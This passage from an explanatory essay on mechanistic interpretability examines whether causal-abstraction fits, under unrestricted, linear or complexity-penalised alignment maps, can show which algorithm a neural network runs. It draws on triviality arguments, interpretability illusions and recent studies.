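They add in a footnote that constructive abstraction deals with interventions constrained by what happens in the model on its inputs. This is true of each coordinate separately, but no input produces the coordinates 4 and 2 together, so the constraint doesn't determine which hidden state that pair should map to.

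The control is real, but it shows only that the later layers turn certain hidden states into certain outputs, and that someone has listed those states. Each of the 4,096 tables has a working list. The lists are compatible as instructions for steering the network, because each specifies different hidden states to write, but many of them conflict as accounts of how the network computes exclusive-or in an ordinary run. The success of one list is therefore no reason to prefer its account to the others.

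Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a system to use information. Geiger and colleagues adopt three criteria for whether something in a system represents a property: it must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the representation must be capable of being wrong. They suggest that the D circuit meets the first two criteria for B1, which indicates whether the first pair matches. Their reasons are that setting B1 to its current value leaves the circuit's behavior unchanged, and that setting it to the other value changes the output as the B circuit predicts.

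The check that nothing changes when a variable keeps its value is the soundness condition again, so every invertible map passes it. The output changes as predicted because the decoder adjusts D2, and ordinary runs of the D circuit never read D1. The circuit therefore does not use the stored information if use requires ordinary runs to depend on the stored value. A weaker definition would require only that some operation on the circuit changes the output in the right way, but then a system uses anything that a map can compute from its state, and the criterion cannot distinguish one algorithm from another.

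## Restrictions that could make a fit informative

Putnam and Searle's triviality arguments target a simple definition of computation that Putnam suggested in 1967. On this definition, a physical system performs a computation if we can map its states to the states of a computational model so that changes in the system match steps of the model.

### From rocks to hidden states

Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four different states, and a program alternates between states A and B. We can map the rock's first and third states to A, and its second and fourth to B. Every change in the rock then matches a step of the program. The mapping requires only that the rock's states differ, so we could match the same rock to the first four states of any other program. Putnam made an argument of this type in 1988, as did Searle in 1992. Geiger and colleagues trace the idea back further,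 to Ian Hinckfuss.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the rock's mapping covers only one run and treats each state of the program as a single item without parts. He requires the program's state to be a list of components, each matched to a separate part of the physical system. These parts must also affect one another according to the program's rules, even in states that the system never happens to enter.

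The rock fails this test. The exclusive-or network also fails if we count its two hidden neurons as its parts and ask whether it runs the algorithm that stores the first bit. One neuron holds the answer and the other holds the second bit. Whichever we copy from the source run, the output is either the source's answer or the base's, and for some inputs the algorithm predicts neither.

An alignment map can meet Chalmers's requirement by changing what counts as a part. The new coordinates are separate from each other, and changing one has the effect the algorithm predicts, but each coordinate depends on both neurons. Requiring parts to be neurons would also exclude useful rotations, so the dispute is now about which re-encodings to allow.

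### Two responses to the theorem

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information. They describe three candidates: each variable has its own neurons, its own linear subspace of the hidden state, or an arbitrary non-linear code. Each assumption permits a different family of maps, and a fit is evidence only if the assumption is true. Their "non-linear representation dilemma" is that linear maps may miss information the network uses, while unrestricted maps fit everything, and there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

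Geiger and colleagues accept the unrestricted relation as a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm, but they ask more of an explanation. If researchers wanted to explain only one network's outputs on one fixed set of inputs, Geiger and colleagues find it hard to imagine what more they could demand. However, researchers see only a sample of a network's behavior, and they also want to know how further training will change the network. They usually study tasks whose limits nobody has defined, such as summarizing a text. An explanation should help with these cases too.

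They also consider two other ways to exclude contrived maps. One relies on a metaphysical account of which properties are natural, and the other on an independent theory of what internal states represent. Either would need a justification beyond control over the output, because contrived maps already provide such control.

On both positions, a fit under an unrestricted map gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to its rivals. They differ mainly in timing. A researcher has to make an assumption about encoding before the search begins, but can check predictive success afterwards.

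### Linear maps

The exclusive-or network shows how much a linear restriction can exclude. Its last layer outputs 1 if the first neuron is above 0.5. With a linear map, the first neuron's value after an exchange is a weighted sum of the neurons' values in the base and source runs. The algorithm that stores the first bit requires an output of 1 exactly when an odd number of the following are 1:

- the source's answer
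- the source's second bit
- the base's second bit

No weighted sum with a cutoff can detect odd numbers, so no linear map fits this algorithm. The algorithm that stores the second bit fails for the same reason. Excluding maps that put the first neuron at exactly 0.5, linear maps can fit only 14 of the 4,096 tables of required outputs that unrestricted maps can fit, even if they can stretch the hidden state as well as rotate it. One of the 14 belongs to the algorithm that stores the answer, and this network does store the answer.

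Partial fits are less reassuring. If V's coordinate is the sum of the two neurons and the other coordinate is the second neuron, the algorithm that stores the first bit gets 12 of the 16 exchanges (75%) right, even though the network doesn't run that algorithm. The restriction works well here partly because only one simple layer follows the exchange. In a deeper network, the later layers can compute some of the non-linear steps that the map cannot, which may be why rotations partly fitted large untrained networks.

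Researchers have used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks. These results show that networks encode some variables linearly, but not that they encode all variables this way, because a search limited to linear maps will miss any that are encoded nonlinearly.

Some small networks store values in a way that a linear map cannot separate. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's size. If a symbol occurred twice, a linear map could not separate the two occurrences, because their vectors lay along the same line, one much larger than the other.

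Another apparent counterexample depended on the choice of variable. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on moves in the board game Othello and found that it encoded the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear code by testing for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of for its color. A piece's color is the exclusive-or of its owner and whose turn it is, so a model can easily encode one linearly and not the other. A researcher who uses only linear maps could therefore miss an algorithm because of how the algorithm's variables describe the board.

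Some of the disagreement is about the word "linear". Engels and colleagues (2025) found features in language models that need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this work as evidence of non-linear encoding, while Geiger and colleagues call the features linear but multi-dimensional. A linear map can isolate and exchange the whole plane that contains the circle, so this case gives no reason to allow non-linear maps.

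One reason to expect linear codes, before seeing any results, is that a layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of its input activations, so it can extract a linearly encoded variable in one step. Neuroscientists use linear maps between brain activity and models for similar reasons, although some consider these maps too permissive and others too restrictive.

A theory of training could give a better reason. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the equations for a simple network that learns about objects with two properties, such as shape and color. Take the direction in the hidden state that leads from circles to squares among red objects, and the corresponding direction among blue objects. If shape has a consistent linear code, the two directions are parallel and the cosine of the angle between them, α, is 1. For a two-layer network without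 non-linear functions, the value at the end of training is

α = (1 − √(*ab*)) / (1 + √(*ab*)).

Here *a* describes the inputs and *b* describes the outputs the network should learn. Each measures how strong the interaction between shape and color is relative to shape alone. This interaction separates red squares and blue circles from the other objects. α is 1 if either *a* or *b* is 0, and 0.6 if both are 0.25. If their product is above 1, α is negative, so the direction for shape tends to reverse when the color changes.

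The interaction is the exclusive-or of the two properties. The theory therefore gives least support to linear maps for tasks like exclusive-or and the comparison of two pairs, where the answer depends on how two variables combine. Yang and colleagues also found that depth strengthens linear codes and that non-linear functions weaken them. They observed the weakening in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. α seldom reaches 1 in realistic networks.

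Researchers could check the encoding assumption by measuring α for a proposed variable before training any alignment map. The measurement doesn't depend on which algorithm they hope to find. If α is low, a linear map may miss the variable, but a high α would not establish that the network uses it.

### A price on complexity

Instead of banning non-linear maps, researchers could charge for them. An earlier generation of interpretability research tried this with probes. A probe is a small model that someone trains to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's hidden states. High accuracy might mean that the network had worked out the property, or only that the probe had. Researchers proposed several ways to tell the difference:

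- Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Accuracy on these labels shows how much the probe can memorize, so only the accuracy above that level counts.
- Pimentel and colleagues (2020) reported the best accuracy for each level of probe complexity, instead of choosing one level.
- Voita and Titov (2020) measured how many bits it takes to send the correct labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A complicated probe costs more bits.

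According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never resolved. Interventions seemed to make the debate unnecessary because they test how a network uses information, not just whether the information is present. The theorem reopens the debate, but about alignment maps instead of probes.

Penalizing a map for each bit needed to specify it would exclude lookup tables. With *N* inputs and two possible outputs, the table for one exchanged variable has *N*² − *N* cells that the map can fill freely, and each cell takes one bit to specify. The total is only 12 bits for exclusive-or (*N* = 4) but 999,000 bits for a task with 1,000 inputs.

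It would be much less effective against maps that recover the inputs and run the algorithm themselves. Such a map can be described by the algorithm plus instructions for reading and writing hidden states. Researchers prefer short algorithms, so these descriptions are short too. The map from the D circuit to the B circuit has a very short description because it makes a single comparison.

We might therefore compare how much computation the map and the algorithm require, and distrust any map that requires as much as the steps it is supposed to reveal. This test would catch the map between the two circuits, because the map makes the same comparison as the B circuit's last step. But it could also reject a correct explanation if the network uses a complicated encoding for a simple algorithm, as the recurrent networks did.

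The result also depends on how complexity is measured. A rotation of a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable angles, while picking out one direction takes only 4,095 numbers. If complexity is measured by the number of adjustable values, a small non-linear network that performs the algorithm's comparison could count as simpler than a full rotation.

Researchers can avoid choosing one level of complexity for the alignment map by reporting the fit at several, as Pimentel and colleagues did for probes. This would have identified the right algorithm in the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use a known one. In their ordinarily trained networks, however, the algorithm that fitted better depended on the map, so fits at several levels don't rank the algorithms unless someone also decides which levels matter.

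### Random networks and new inputs

Researchers can compare a trained network with a random one without a theory of how networks encode information. They train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and count only how much better the map does on the trained network. This comparison reveals maps that would succeed on any network, like the reversible maps that fitted untrained Pythia models. Arora and colleagues (2024) had already adapted Hewitt and Liang's control to interventions on language models.

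Comparing a trained network with a random one can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network but not the random one. It also can't detect an algorithm when the map already scores 100% on the random network, because no trained network can score higher, even one that uses the algorithm. A lack of improvement then shows that the map is too powerful for the test, not that the algorithm is absent.

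Success on new kinds of input is closer to what Geiger and colleagues want from an explanation. They imagine a child who can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the two items in each pair, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the original explanation was too general, and the child may have learned to recognize sameness only among faces.

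Some evidence suggests that finding an algorithm's variables can help with such predictions. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that the variables helped predict how a language model would handle variations on a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira instead. Roughly, the model succeeds if it matches the new input to its existing procedure.

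Testing on new inputs rules out memorized maps, as the test with new names did for the untrained Pythia model, but not maps that perform a general calculation. If the D circuit handles arrows correctly, the map to the B circuit will also work for arrows, because comparing D1 with D2 still shows whether the second pair matches.

This map would also appear to predict the circuit's mistakes. Suppose the D circuit recognizes the first pair correctly but gives the wrong final answer. The map calculates B2, the variable for whether the second pair matches, from that answer, so B2 will be wrong too. A researcher who saw errors in B2 predict errors in the output might conclude that the circuit uses B2, although the map had only re-encoded the answer. A fair test would check whether B2 predicts mistakes better than a direct reading of the answer from the same hidden state.

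A failure on new inputs is also ambiguous, because a network can use an algorithm for only one kind of input. An explanation that states this limit may be correct. Researchers can avoid adjusting the limit to suit their results by choosing the new inputs before they train the map.

### Interventions near natural states

None of these tests addresses the hidden pathways that even a search restricted to linear maps can exploit. Makelov and colleagues (2023) called the result an "interpretability illusion".

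A very small network can show the mechanism. Its input *x* is 0 or 1, and its three hidden neurons hold *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third. In ordinary runs, the third neuron carries *x* to the output, the first has no effect, and the second never changes. We can exchange either the third neuron or a direction that mixes the first and second neurons equally:

| Run | Hidden state | Output |
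|---|---|---|
| Base, *x* = 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Source, *x* = 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Base with the third neuron from the source | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Base with the mixed direction from the source | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |

Both exchanges produce the source's output, and still do if we swap the base and the source. But the mixed direction reads *x* from a neuron that has no effect and writes it to a neuron that never varies, so its perfect score is not evidence of how *x* normally reaches the output.

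Allowing only reachable hidden states would exclude both exchanges, including the right one, because no input produces either of the last two states in the table.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), which Geiger co-wrote, raises a similar objection to the original definition. It shows that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions, so a method for detecting illusions may reject explanations that everyone wants to keep. (Geiger is also an author of the later conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.)

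Another part of the reply is that the disputed explanations still predict and control the network's behavior. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, think this resolves the dispute once everyone states their goals. It does for someone who wants to steer the network, but a researcher who wants to know which algorithm the network runs still has to exclude the mixed direction.

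In practice, interventions often produce hidden states that differ from natural ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examined three popular methods. One adds the average difference between two groups of hidden states, another edits features found by a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks hidden states into many simpler features), and the third is distributed alignment search. In all three cases, the difference between altered and natural states was larger than the difference between two samples of natural states.

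Whether this matters depends on the claim. A later presentation of *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* at a 2026 conference distinguishes finding "a" pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway. In the three-neuron network, the mixed direction supports only the claim of finding "a" pathway.

The presentation also explains why some departures are harmless. Suppose the next layer subtracts one neuron's activation from another's. Adding 1 to both activations may produce an unnatural hidden state, but it doesn't change the difference or anything that depends on it. The change is harmless for a claim about the difference, but it could mislead someone making a claim about what each neuron contributes.

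The presentation proposes a training objective meant to keep interventions closer to natural states. It rewards a map for producing the hidden state that the network would be expected to have naturally if the algorithm's variables had the intended values, rather than considering only the final output. Adding this objective reduced the divergence from natural states in an artificial task and in a language model that judged prices. It could also improve interventions on inputs unlike those used in training.

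In the three-neuron network, the natural state for *x* = 1 is 1, 0, 1, so this objective would penalize the mixed direction and favor one that moves the first and third neurons together. That removes the illusion, but the new direction gives the first neuron as much weight as the third, even though only the third carries the variable to the output.

The objective would not exclude every vacuous map either. In the exclusive-or network, one non-linear map undoes the network's comparison and then repeats it. This map always produces the natural hidden state for the algorithm's two bits, so it would meet the objective perfectly. A linear map can't do this for all inputs. Keeping interventions natural is therefore more useful alongside a limit on the map than instead of one.

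### Several explanations under one restriction

Even with a severe limit on the map, several algorithms can fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues tested networks small enough to count the explanations that fit. They required each of an algorithm's variables to correspond to a set of neurons, with some activations standing for 0 and others for 1, and did not allow any re-encoding.

One of their networks computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They listed 56 logical formulas that would give the right outputs and tested two of them with interchange interventions. One formula checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both formulas fitted perfectly, with 159 perfect mappings in total.

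Many of these mappings put the same formula in different neurons, so there are fewer than 159 competing algorithms. A network with spare neurons may also compute the answer in more than one way at once. But Méloux and colleagues count the mappings as incompatible because each describes a different path from the inputs to the output, and interchange-intervention accuracy gives no reason to choose one.

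The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of mappings, probably because it left fewer neurons free, but the reduction stopped being significant after four functions. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

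These networks are tiny, and large ones might behave differently, but size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognized handwritten digits.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies this idea to interpretability, and argues that identifiability picks out a class of explanations consistent with the evidence, not a unique truth. How much this matters depends on how the explanations in the class differ. The theorem of Zaghw and colleagues lets a researcher safely ignore differences that come only from re-encoding coordinates within a group. But if the class contains both And-Or and And-Or-And, the researcher still doesn't know which algorithm the network uses.

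*Position* (2026) recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. These include, for causal abstraction, that the match between the network and the algorithm holds under intervention and, for exchanges of raw activations, that the exchange does not activate a dormant circuit. Stating these assumptions lets readers challenge them, but they may still be false.

*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* responds to Sutter and colleagues by taking candidate variables from linguistic theory. For example, a researcher might look for the feature behind vowel harmony, a rule in some languages that makes the vowels in a word resemble each other. Linguists proposed these rules for independent reasons, not to fit the network. But the approach limits only the algorithms, not the maps, so an unrestricted map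 can still fit two linguistic theories that give the same outputs.

The 2026 benchmark by Méloux and colleagues introduces a measure, the causal abstraction error, that also checks the parts of the system an explanation leaves out. It scrambles those parts and counts any effect on the result as an error. In six experiments with deliberately broken explanations, this measure detected the broken explanation every time, while interchange-intervention accuracy detected it in two.

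The check would reject our lookup-table map for exclusive-or as we first described it. The map's unused coordinate identifies the base input, including its second bit, so scrambling that coordinate changes the output. But we can give the algorithm a second variable, W, for the second bit and assign the coordinate to W. The same map then fits exchanges of V, W or both, and no unused coordinate remains to scramble. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not by itself prevent contrived maps.

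Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without needing to know what it is or fit it to either network. First they make altered versions of each network by changing components that do not affect its behavior on the task. Then they measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's hidden states into another's. If one network resembles the other as closely as it resembles its own altered versions, the two probably use the same algorithm.

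Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted its entries, and they made 100 networks from each program. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia model averaged 0.13, while pairs within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92. Earlier studies had also found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

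This suggests a test for rival algorithms. Researchers could build networks known to run each candidate and see which of them the trained network resembles. They could start with the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use And-Or and And-Or-And. The theorem would not guarantee the result, because the map could not be chosen arbitrarily. But the test would still depend on linear similarity, and two networks can run the same algorithm with very different codes. A low score could therefore mean that the trained network runs another algorithm, or that it encodes the same one in a way the comparison cannot detect.
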